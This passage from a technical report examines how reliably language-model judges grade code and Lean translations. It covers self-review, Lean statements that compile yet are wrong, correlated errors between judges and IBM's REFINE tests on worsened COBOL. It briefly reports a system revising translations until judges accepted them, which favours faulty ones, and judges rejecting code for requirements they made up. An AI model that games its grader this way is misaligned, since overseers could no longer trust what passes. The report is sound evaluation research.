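The models solved more tasks with the judge's feedback than on their first attempt in all nine rows. Compared with the model's own review, the judge's feedback did better in six rows, equally well in one and worse in two. The largest gain over the first attempt was 24 points, for Llama on administration tasks, but the gain over Llama's own review was only 12 points. Averaged over the nine rows, the models solved 65% of tasks at first, 70% after their own review and 73% with the judge's feedback, so more than half of the improvement came from asking the model to review its own work.

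### When a restatement hides the fault

In both methods, the final comparison uses the model's description or pseudocode instead of the script itself, so a wrong or vague restatement can hide a fault. For example, the `-mtime 30` command lacks its plus sign, but the model may describe the usual command instead and write "deletes log files more than 30 days old", which corrects the fault. It may also write "deletes old log files", which is too vague to reveal the fault. Either description matches the task, so the judge accepts the command.

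Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, measured how often models' explanations of Python programs reflect changes to the code. They took 50 short human-written programs and made three altered versions of each, such as one with a wrong constant or a missing statement. Then they asked models to explain the code in plain English. GPT-4's explanations reflected the change for 49% of the altered programs and GPT-5.2's for 85%.

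GPT-4 failed in both ways. When the researchers removed the line that advances an index in a sorting program, GPT-4 still wrote that the program advances it. In another program, they changed the output from wallet balances to shopping cart contents but left the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 reported that the program printed wallet balances. Of GPT-5.2's 22 failures, 12 involved statements that the researchers had removed, repeated or moved, so omissions and execution order were again weak points.

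Results were worse for larger programs. In a separate set of programs, GPT-4 captured 76% of the changes to single functions but only 17% of the changes to multithreaded programs. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on this set. In Bash or COBOL, a model probably relies more on what such code usually does, and its restatements may leave out more faults than they would in Python.

A team that uses either method should therefore show the judge the original code again in the final step. The team can also ask for a description that diagnoses faults. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) found that summaries helped models fix bugs when the summaries diagnosed a fault instead of neutrally describing the code. Asking the model to treat the code as possibly incorrect produced more useful summaries, though the benefit varied by model.

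### Manuals, coding standards and tools

A judge that does not know a language might grade better if given the manual. The evidence that this helps comes mainly from writing code, where a syntax summary raised GPT-5's success rate on Cangjie tasks from 5% to 50%. The benefit may not carry over to grading, because Thimmaiah and colleagues found that models can understand a rule and still not apply it to a program.

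A manual can supply the meaning of a symbol or the parameters of a library function. However, a judge that chooses what to look up may skip `-mtime 30` if it is confident in its own interpretation, even a wrong one. It may be better for an ordinary program to extract every command and option from the script and add the matching manual entries to the prompt. Manuals also contain little about good practice. A COBOL manual describes the status field, but not whether a particular bank requires a check after every `READ`.

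Local coding standards can fill that gap, but only with rules that someone has written down. A standard might specify that the bank never rounds an amount before the final step, which the judge could not learn from public COBOL. The IBM study offers a way to collect some of the unwritten habits, because experts who read what the judges had missed had to spell out what they would have noticed themselves. A checker can then handle rules with a fixed pattern, leaving the judge those that need interpretation, such as a rule that error messages should help the operator.

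Tools supply facts about what the code does. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, let judges run code before choosing between two solutions to hard Python problems. Each pair contained a correct solution and a faulty one written by GPT-4. A judge based on GPT-3.5 picked the correct solution in 31% of pairs without the tool and 71% with it. The accuracy of ArenaHard, a more elaborate judge based on GPT-4o, rose from 38% to 72% with the tool.

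Without the tool, both judges did worse than guessing, apparently because they preferred the style of GPT-4's code. Part of the gain therefore came from overcoming that bias, and a judge without the bias would gain less. On simple coding tasks, where judges based on GPT-4-class models were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the added complexity may have introduced errors.

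The tool could write additional tests, but they would cover only the cases the judge identifies. If the judge misreads `-mtime 30`, it may not create an old log file to test. Even a perfect test run shows only what a program does, so the judge also needs the bank's requirements.

### Choosing a remedy

When experts find a fault that the judge missed, a direct question can help them find out why. For a `READ` without a status check, they could ask, "Does the program check whether the `READ` in line 210 succeeded, and does it need to?" The answer suggests what to try next:

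| Judge's answer | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The check is missing and the program needs it. | The judge knows the rule but did not look. | A hint from a checker, or a separate question about each `READ` |
| The check is missing but the program doesn't need it. | The judge does not know the rule. | The relevant manual entry or coding standard, followed by the same question |
| The program makes the check, although it does not. | The judge misreads the code. | A rule-based checker, or a test in which the `READ` fails |

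A direct question can lead the judge to an answer, so the experts should also ask it about programs that contain the check. If the judge reports a missing check there too, a hint would only add false alarms. After the team changes the prompt, the experts need to read a fresh sample of accepted programs and look also for the kinds of fault the judge used to catch, because IBM's judges, when given hints, missed some faults they had found without them.

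## Judging meaning in Lean, where code can compile and still be wrong

Lean's compiler checks every proof, so a finished proof doesn't need a judge. A judge is useful for checking whether the theorem is the one its author intended, which the compiler can't do.

Judging meaning matters most in autoformalization, the translation of mathematics from English into Lean, which language models now do in bulk. Mistranslations can go unnoticed for a long time. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recounts how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Theheart of the problem had been lost in Lean, where the statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until then.

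### Four statements that compile

Take the claim "if an integer a is less than an integer b, then a − b is negative". A faithful translation is:

`theorem diff_neg (a b : ℤ) (h : a < b) : a - b < 0 := by sorry`

The brackets hold the assumptions, which are that a and b are integers (ℤ) and that a is less than b. The claim comes after them. The word `sorry` stands in for the proof, so Lean can check that the statement is well formed before anyone proves it. Three altered versions compile just as well:

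| Fault | Lean statement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | `(a b : ℤ) : a - b < 0` | False, for example when a is 2 and b is 1 |
| Changed domain | `(a b : ℕ) (h : a < b) : a - b < 0` | False, because subtraction in the natural numbers (ℕ) stops at zero, so 1 − 2 is 0 |
| Contradictory assumptions | `(a b : ℤ) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < a) : a - b < 0` | True but empty, because no two integers meet both conditions |

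The first two versions are false, so attempts to prove them will fail and someone may look for the reason. The third is easy to prove because its assumptions contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous.

Real cases are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns a repeating word whose shortest period is N, and the Lean statement assumes that no number smaller than N is a period. This includes zero, but shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so no word satisfies the assumption.

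Other faults depend on the conventions of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent translated the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translated statement is false, though it looks right, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

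### How much the compiler leaves open

The agent in that study used GPT-5.2 and could search Mathlib and run the compiler. It translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and 198 of its translations (87%) compiled. The two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both accepted only 131 (58% of the 227). Human reviewers then examined the other 67 that compiled, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong.

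Access to the compiler explains part of the gap. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With the compiler's messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until the errors disappear can produce valid Lean that states a different theorem.

Newer models translate statements into Lean much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2 was the only judge in this comparison. It accepted each model's translations for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for its own translations made without tools.

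### How often judges are wrong

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, built a test for judges of Lean translations called ConsistencyCheck. It has 859 Lean statements with their English originals, taken from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises. Two annotators who knew Lean compared each pair independently, and a third made the final decision. These are the results for five of the seven judges, in percent:

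| Judge | Accuracy | True pass rate | Accepted statements that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 96.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 88.9 |
| CriticLean 14B | 79.1 | 87.3 | 80.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2 | 93.3 | 75.7 |

Even the best judge was wrong about 14% of the time. The figures imply that GPT-5 accepted fewer than a fifth of the faulty statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly a third, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about half. GPT-5 would therefore have been a better choice than Gemini for someone who mainly wants to keep faulty statements out, even though it was less accurate overall.

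People wrote the Lean statements in this test, but the annotators still found errors in 16.4% of those from miniF2F and 38.5% of those from ProofNet. One ProofNet exercise has 11 where the English has √11, and requires a degree below 80 instead of at most 80. Some of the errors depend on how an error is defined, because the annotators also rejected statements that gave away an answer the English problem had left open.

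The number of statements counted as incorrect also depends on the auditor. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses labels from a different audit, which classes 204 of 367 ProofNet statements (56%) as incorrect. A team that treats expert-written statements as correct without checking them will sometimes count a judge's correct rejection as a mistake.

On those 367 statements, GPT-5.5 accepted 13% of the faulty ones and rejected 8% of the correct ones. This suggests that judges have improved since ConsistencyCheck, although the two sets of labels are not directly comparable.

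Ammanamanchi and colleagues used models to search for faults. They took 92 problems from sources with known errors and asked six questions about each, one per type of fault. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. It answered 55% of the questions correctly. Based on these figures, a judge that never reported a fault would have answered about 85% correctly. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 54% for wrong definitions and 15% for mistakes in how the Lean code expressed the mathematics.

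The two studies used different models and problems, but the question each judge was asked probably also affected the results. Many judges in ConsistencyCheck were too lenient when asked whether a translation was correct, while GPT-5.2 reported too many faults when asked to look for one type at a time. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using this kind of search as a first screen, with experts reviewing whatever it flags. It would be a poor way to reject statements automatically because it flags too many faults.

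### Why better translations make rejections less reliable

Zhang and colleagues accept a translation only if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9 points out of 10. The results of this rule matched the majority view of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by Aristotle. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections.

Rejections were far less reliable for the newer translators. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiled translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classed only four as translation errors. They attributed 32 to errors by GPT-5.2, 11 to a defective textbook statement, and the remaining seven to one or both of these causes. GPT-5.2 had given two nearly identical translations 10 points and 2 points.

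In this review, Claude Opus 5.5 was partly checking its own work. In an earlier trial against human labels, the same procedure had missed about one error in six. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved the two statements equivalent.

The arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose that a share e of the compiling translations is wrong, that the judge's false pass rate is m, and that it rejects a share f of the correct translations. Then the share of its rejections that are real errors is:

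e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, that falls to 8%, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. The same calculation applies to COBOL or Bash, so a team that switches to a better coding model should recheck how many of its judge's rejections are justified.

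### Smaller questions and second opinions

In *Beyond Gold Standards*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) tried to improve judges by having them score nine properties of a translation separately, including quantifiers, constants and operators. They asked two people to rank three translations of each of 100 statements, then compared those rankings with the judges'. GPT-5.4's rankings matched the first person's on 61% of pairs of ProofNet translations when it gave one overall score and on 75% when it scored the properties separately. Separate scoring gave the highest pairwise agreement in 17 of 20 comparisons.

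This puts the judges about level with human agreement, which was low. The two people gave the same complete ranking for 38% of the miniF2F statements and 22% of the ProofNet ones. Ranking translations is also different from deciding whether one is correct.

The evidence for splitting a statement into components is weaker when the judge has to accept or reject the whole statement. LeanScorer splits statements this way and has a model grade each component. In Mei and Douglas's tests on ProofNet, this mostly made the judge stricter. LeanScorer with GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of the 204 faulty statements, compared with 26 when GPT-5.5 judged each statement as a whole, but it flagged 28% of the correct statements instead of 8%.

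A second judge has a similar drawback. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, tested two open models on 800 correct Lean statements and four slightly altered, faulty versions of each:

| Judge | True pass rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 67.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.7% | 9.5% |
| Both must accept | 59.7% | 5.8% |

If the two models' errors were independent, both would accept a faulty statement less than 1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.8%, so they mostly missed the same faults, which is unsurprising for two models from the same company. Combining models from different companies does not necessarily solve the problem. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted in *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 17.

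The pair of judges also erred in different directions on different kinds of mathematics. On CombiBench, they accepted 65% of the translations by Guo and colleagues' own system, while human experts accepted 49%. That system could revise its translations until the judges accepted them, which favours translations that the judges wrongly accept. But the judges also accepted too many translations from a rival system that could not revise its work this way, 36% compared with the experts' 22%. On FormalMath-Lite, a broader set of problems, they accepted too few of the same rival's translations, 85% compared with the experts' 92%.

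Another approach is back-translation, in which a model that sees only the Lean turns it into English and a judge compares the result with the original informal statement. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses this alongside a direct comparison of the Lean with the textbook. *AIProver* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each make two comparisons, one of which involves turning the Lean into English, and accepts a theorem only if it passes all four. The translator may write down the usual theorem instead of the one in the code, which is the same risk as with descriptions of Bash scripts. Mei and Douglas remove comments from the Lean first so that the translator has to rely on the code.

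Letting a judge decline to answer also helps. The prompt in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tells the judge to choose "uncertain" if it lacks a definition or a diagram, and not to treat a difficult statement as a mistranslation.

### Proving that two statements are equivalent

If a correct Lean statement already exists, Lean can help compare a new translation with it. A method called BEq tries to prove each statement from the other. If both proofs succeed, the two are equivalent, even if they look different.

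Logical equivalence alone would be too weak a test. Any two true theorems imply each other, because you can prove either one without using the other. By that standard, "2 + 2 = 4" would be a good translation of Pythagoras' theorem. BEq therefore limits the proof methods and checks that each proof uses the other statement.

An equivalence proof can confirm that a translation is good, but a failed attempt to find one does not show that the translation is bad. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same statements. BEq proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 that looked different even after normalisation. The other 70 remained undecided, because the search for a proof may have stopped too early. The method also requires a correct reference translation, which is a demanding condition given the errors in ProofNet.

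### Checks for empty and false theorems

A program can detect two of the faults in the worked example without a judge or a reference. It can try numbers in the version missing a hypothesis and find that it fails for a = 2 and b = 1. It can also replace the conclusion of the contradictory version with `False`. If Lean can still prove the theorem, the assumptions contradict each other.

Mei and Douglas apply both ideas to translations of a reference work on special functions. Their numerical check converts a Lean statement into calculations, samples points that satisfy its assumptions and tests whether the claim holds. Their vacuity check replaces the conclusion of a finished theorem with a meaningless placeholder and sees whether the proof still works. It also flags theorems that Lean can prove by trivial means. They combine these checks with a direct judgement by GPT-5.5 and a back-translation,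 and flag a statement if any of them fails:

| Statements | Method | Faulty share of accepted statements | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Special functions | All checks | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | GPT-5.5 alone | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | All checks | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 alone | 14.8% | 8.0% |
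| ProofNet | All checks | 9.2% | 14.7% |

The combination misses fewer faulty statements but flags many more that are labelled correct. Some of those labels are wrong. When experts reviewed the flags on statements from *Beyond Compilation* that were labelled correct, they found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms.

The numerical check was by far the most precise. All 41 of the supposedly correct statements it flagged in that set had real defects. On ProofNet, all 85 of its flags were on statements already labelled incorrect. On research-level mathematics, four of its 12 flags were false alarms, because the program had converted some data structures wrongly. The vacuity check added little on *Beyond Compilation*, where it found one new defect and raised ten false alarms, but only its simple tests could run because these statements had no finished proofs.

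Its value is clearer in a case where every judge, and every other method in the comparison, accepted a faulty Lean statement. The source lists the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase. No list of all the zeros can satisfy that assumption, so the theorem was vacuous, even though its proof compiled.

In *Beyond Compilation*, most of the defects that the numerical check found were in the textbooks rather than the translations. One textbook claim gives a bound with a single constant C. For the exponential function, this would require |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z, which no constant can satisfy as z approaches zero. The Lean version was faithful to the textbook, so the judges were right to call it a good translation, but it could not be proved.

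Both checks have gaps. The numerical check cannot handle many limits and infinite sums, may miss a single bad point, and does not detect when the Lean covers fewer cases than the English. For example, if the Lean says "every positive number" where the English says "every number", a true theorem stays true and the check still passes. A judge or a person still has to find that kind of fault.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a human reviewer evidence about whether a theorem needs each of its hypotheses. The tool removes each hypothesis in turn and looks for a counterexample to the remaining statement or a proof of it. A counterexample shows that the theorem needs the hypothesis. A proof shows that it does not, which may mean that the translator added a condition absent from the English. On 1,527 labelled statements, between 88% and 96% of the tool's flags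 were correct.

False alarms can introduce errors if a system rewrites every translation that fails a check. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, prove that such a system can turn a correct first draft into a wrong final answer only if some check rejects the draft. Adding a check can therefore lead the system to accept more wrong translations, because the check may reject a correct one and then pass a wrong replacement. In their experiments, removing a check on the chain of reasoning hurt results on ProofNet but not on everyday inferences translated into Isabelle, another proof language. It is safer to keep the original draft and have a person review the failed check before a model rewrites the translation.

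### From Lean to COBOL and Bash

Lean is a favourable case for a judge. The statements are usually short, the English is fairly precise, and anyone can look up Mathlib's definitions. Researchers also have plenty of graded examples; *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) alone provides 3,752 labelled translations. A bank's COBOL specialists could hardly grade that many programs, and the requirements they work from are probably vaguer than a textbook exercise. Error rates measured on Lean may therefore understate how often a judge would be wrong about COBOL.

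Equivalence proofs do not transfer well to other languages; Froimovich and colleagues considered them impractical for COBOL and Java. Running code on sampled inputs serves much the same purpose as the numerical check and is easier in most languages. The testing counterpart of the vacuity check is to replace a program with one that does nothing and see whether the tests still pass, as they did for some of the Java tasks that Crupi and colleagues examined.

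Verdicts can also go out of date in any language. Che and colleagues show how editing one definition changes the meaning of theorems whose text stays the same, and their tool sends earlier reviews of those theorems back to the reviewer. Editing a COBOL copybook can likewise change the meaning of every program that uses it, so a team should record which version of the copybook the judge saw.

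## Testing a judge on deliberately worsened code

A team with no expert grades can test whether a judge tells better code from worse. The team takes an answer to a task, makes worse versions of it, and checks whether the judge scores them in the right order. The team only has to know which of two versions is better, not how good each one is.

*Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes REFINE, a system IBM uses to test judges on deliberately worsened COBOL code. REFINE compares the judges' overall performance, and IBM's model-training teams use the ones it selected when deciding whether to release a model. The group later used seeded faults to catalogue judges' blind spots.

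### Making three versions

For each COBOL task, REFINE produces a good, a middling and a poor answer. How it does so depends on the task.

IBM has three Llama 3 models, with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, translate the same COBOL into Java. The smaller models make mistakes, such as leaving out rare cases or writing invalid Java, so IBM doesn't have to invent the faults.

IBM wrote a decoder called DeQrease to produce worsened summaries of programs. A decoder picks each next token from those the model considers likely. DeQrease keeps only the top few candidates, eight in the first test, and shifts probability from the most likely towards the others. It also uses a temperature of 7, which evens out the odds. On its own, that temperature would turn a 90% to 10% preference between two tokens into about 58% to 42%. To keep the text on topic, DeQrease first copies part of the good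 summary, 70% of its length for the middling version and 40% for the poor one, and then generates the rest. In the paper's example, the summary of a program that analyses a graph drifts into misspelt remarks about how widely people use COBOL.

For code generation, Llama 3 405B is prompted to put two syntax or logic errors into COBOL from a client's business application, such as writing `PERFROM` instead of `PERFORM`, reversing a comparison or deleting an `END-IF`. The model then changes half of the names in this middling version to make the poor one.

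### Filtering and scoring

A small model may translate an easy paragraph better than a large one, so REFINE has language models score every version out of 100 in two directions. For a summary, the forward score rates how well the summary describes the program, and the reverse score rates how well the program fits the summary. REFINE averages the two scores and keeps a set of three versions only if the average does not rise from the good version to the middling one, or from the middling one to the poor one.

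The judge under test then scores the versions in the remaining sets. For one task x with k versions, REFINE calculates:

α(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ 1[s(o<sub>u</sub>) > s(o<sub>v</sub>)]

Here s is the judge's score, and the sum runs over every pair in which o<sub>u</sub> is the better version. The bracket equals 1 if the judge scores the better version higher and 0 otherwise. The judge's alignment score is the average of α over all tasks.

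Suppose a judge gives the good, middling and poor versions 6, 6 and 3. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly but ties good with middling, so it scores 2/3. A judge that picks whole numbers from 1 to 7 at random will, on average, tie one pair in seven and rank half of the rest correctly, for a score of 3/7, or about 0.43. A judge that gives every version a 6 scores 0, less than random guessing.

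The test penalises ties because a judge that gave every version the same score would otherwise get full marks. But the filter allows ties, so a set can contain two versions that the filter rated equal. A judge that also rates them equal loses a third of the marks for that set.

### Twelve judges for COBOL

IBM tested 12 judge configurations, made up of six models with two prompts each. All of them scored answers from 1 to 7. The test data came from these sources:

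| Task | Starting material | Filter models | Sets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, first round | 285 synthetic COBOL programs | Llama 3 405B, Mistral Medium | 147 |
| Summaries, second round | The same programs | Llama 3 405B, Mistral Medium | 138 |
| Translation to Java | 241 snippets from IBM's product tests | Llama 3 405B | 174 |
| Code generation | 300 paragraphs from a client's application | Llama 3 405B, Mistral Medium | 234 |

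Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, failed all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder 33B, which specialises in code, did surprisingly badly on summaries and translation. On code generation, every model except Llama 3.2 3B scored high, and the scores were too close to tell which was best.

Fandina and colleagues take the DeepSeek Coder result as a reason to test judges on the actual task instead of trusting their general strength. The advice is sensible, but the scoring rule may have contributed to the result. A judge that gives many answers the same score loses marks for each tie, even if it would have picked the better answer in a direct comparison. Such ties were very common for Qwen3 32B in CodeJudgeBench.

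For the second round of summaries, IBM made the differences smaller by copying more of the good summary. The gap between good and middling fell from 11.8 to 7.3 points on the filter's scale, and the gap between middling and poor from 18.4 to 13.0. The three best judges from the first round all did worse on the new data. The researchers then rewrote the prompt, and two of the three improved.

Fandina and colleagues report that REFINE helped IBM find configurations that raised alignment scores from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks. IBM keeps the final configurations secret, so outsiders can examine only the prompt revision for summaries. The new prompt is almost a copy of the filter's forward prompt, with the same list of deductions. It also lets the judge use decimals, so a judge that used to give two answers a 6 can now give them 6.4 and 6.2. With steps of 0.1, random guessing would score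 0.49 instead of 0.43.

Decimal scores can make a judge more useful if it can detect differences too small to show in whole numbers. But copying the filter's criteria also makes the judge more similar to the filter that selected the test data, which would raise the judge's test score whether or not those criteria are right.

### When judges select the test

The filter removed 48% of the summary sets in the first round and 52% in the second. It also removed 28% of the translations and 22% of the code-generation sets. Many of these removals were probably right, but some may have discarded the cases a team most needs.

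Suppose the worsened COBOL has a field too short for the amount it has to hold, and neither filter model, Llama 3 405B or Mistral Medium, detects the fault. Their scores for the two versions then differ only by accident, so the pair has roughly an even chance of being ranked correctly. Sets with faults that the filter models detect nearly always pass the filter. The finished test therefore contains too many faults that these models detect and too few that they miss. Both models are also candidate judges, and another candidate that is better at detecting field-length faults would get little credit for it.

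Llama 3 405B has a particularly large role in code generation, where it inserted the errors, helped select which sets to keep, and was then tested as a candidate.

Fandina and colleagues describe the filter as about ten times as sensitive as the judges under test. A 100-point scale and a longer prompt may well help a model report small differences, but they do not improve its knowledge of COBOL. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025), another IBM paper, which shares three authors with the REFINE paper, warns that checking a judge with another language model creates "a recursive loop with no independent ground truth". The warning also applies to REFINE's filter.

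*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of such a filter in human languages, using pairs of sentences that test a model's grammar. A language model flagged some pairs that human speakers had approved, and the tested models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these. Removing flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random. The flagged pairs were harder in all 70 combinations of filter and tested model. No comparable measurement exists for COBOL, which the filter models have probably learned less well than the grammar of human languages.

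A filter from another company would help less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to general prompts. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers also estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

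n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.206, so the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap among 71 models that answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models share few errors, but the weak ones were right only about two thirds of the time, which makes them poor filters.

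Running the code is a better filter where possible. If a worsened program fails a test that the original passes, it is certainly worse on that point, regardless of how a model rates it. For summaries and untestable code, an expert could read some of the removed sets. Code generation had only 66 of these, and any real fault among them would be one the filter models had underrated.

### Faults that a judge can spot without knowing COBOL

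A compiler would catch `PERFROM`, so a team that already compiles every program before grading learns little from a judge that can spot it. Some of the other differences can also be spotted with little knowledge of COBOL. In the code-generation test, the instructions mention the variable and file names, so a judge can find the changed names by comparing the code with the instructions. A judge can mark down a rambling summary for its bad English, and a Java parser would reject some of the small models' translations. These shortcuts may explain why so many judges scored high on code generation.

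Realistic faults are harder for judges to detect than artificial ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog programs. For 42 designs, it included both a faulty version written by a language model and one with a single automatic change, such as a swapped operator. Across all models, the judges accepted the version with a real fault in 28 of 504 cases and the version with an artificial fault in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that an artificial change stands out, while a model's own mistake sits in code that looks right throughout. The real faults came mostly from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, and those of current models may be subtler.

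REFINE's translation data has an advantage here because its faults are mistakes that models really made. But those models were very small, so a team could get more useful material by collecting failed attempts from the coding model it uses.

### What the order of scores leaves out

A judge can get a perfect alignment score and still be useless for deciding which programs to accept, because alignment depends only on how the versions' scores compare with each other. If a team accepts every program that scores 5 or more, and the judge gives the three versions 7, 6 and 5, all the faulty code passes. If the judge gives them 3, 2 and 1, the team rejects the good version too.

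Mahmud's full set of 114 Verilog designs shows how much this matters. Each judge saw one program at a time and had to call it correct or faulty:

| Judge | True pass rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 26% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 both caught nearly all the faults, but GPT-4.1 also rejected most of the correct programs. The two would have scored about the same on a test made only of faulty programs. Some of these rejections came from misapplied Verilog rules, and others from requirements the judge had made up.

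The judge may also lower its score for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked the explanations and found that Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty programs but identified the real fault in only 41%. Across all models, 94% of the correct detections identified the real fault. This check takes little expertise with seeded faults, because the team knows which line it changed and can look for it in the explanation.

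A seeded change is sometimes not a fault. Mahmud removed six supposedly faulty programs that did the same thing as the correct ones and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. These programs had accounted for half of the faults that the judges appeared to miss. Some filtering is therefore necessary, even if language models should not do it.

### Adding harmless changes

A judge might lower its score just because a program looks edited or unusual. A team can check for this by including edits that don't change what the program does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) did this with 134 C, C++ and Java programs that a programming contest had accepted. They inserted single faults, such as a loop that stops one step early, and also made harmless edits, such as adding a comment or replacing `i++` with `++i` in a loop header.

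The judges estimated the probability that the contest would accept each program. The table shows how often the estimate fell by more than 0.05 after each kind of edit, counting only programs that the judge had rated at 0.5 or more before the edit. The last column gives the chance that the same judge rates a randomly chosen accepted submission above a randomly chosen rejected one, based on 517 real submissions. Guessing would score 50%.

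| Judge | Reacted to fault | Reacted to harmless edit | Ranking of real submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 12% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 15% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 1% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 8% | 77% |

DeepSeek ranked real submissions best but also reacted most often to harmless edits. Claude reacted to only one of 129 harmless edits but was the weakest at ranking real submissions. The results on seeded faults alone gave no reason to prefer DeepSeek to GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek was clearly better on real code. The judges also saw the contestants' notes and chat logs for the real submissions but not for the edited programs, which may explain part of the difference.

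A judge's detection rate also depends on which model introduces the faults. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, had two models worsen the same answers and compared how often judges lowered their verdicts. Changing the model that worsened the answers shifted the detection rate by 7.5 points on average. On school mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash detected 49% of the faults introduced by Qwen 3.8 Max and 68% of those introduced by Kimi K3, although it judged 98% of the unaltered answers correctly.

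The same kind of test can show how a judge's accuracy varies between languages. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged answers in four human languages in the same ways, such as by dropping sentences or changing numbers. A small Qwen model chose the original over the damaged version in about 82% of comparisons in English and 66% in Swahili. These figures are rough because KC used only ten answers per language.

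### Would experts choose the same judge?

Fandina and colleagues do not compare REFINE's ranking of judges with one based on expert grades. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) made such a comparison for automatic measures of text quality, such as counting the words that a text shares with a reference. They ranked the measures by how well each tracked deliberate damage and again by how well each matched human judgments, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

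For questions in Czech and Slovak, the correlation reached 0.96. For English summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model worsened the text and how the researchers prompted it. For translation from English to Czech, it was between 0.28 and 0.49. Worsened text can therefore be an excellent substitute for human grades or a poor one, depending on the task. Nobody has published the correlation for COBOL, and measuring it would require some expert grades.

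### Simulating models and judges

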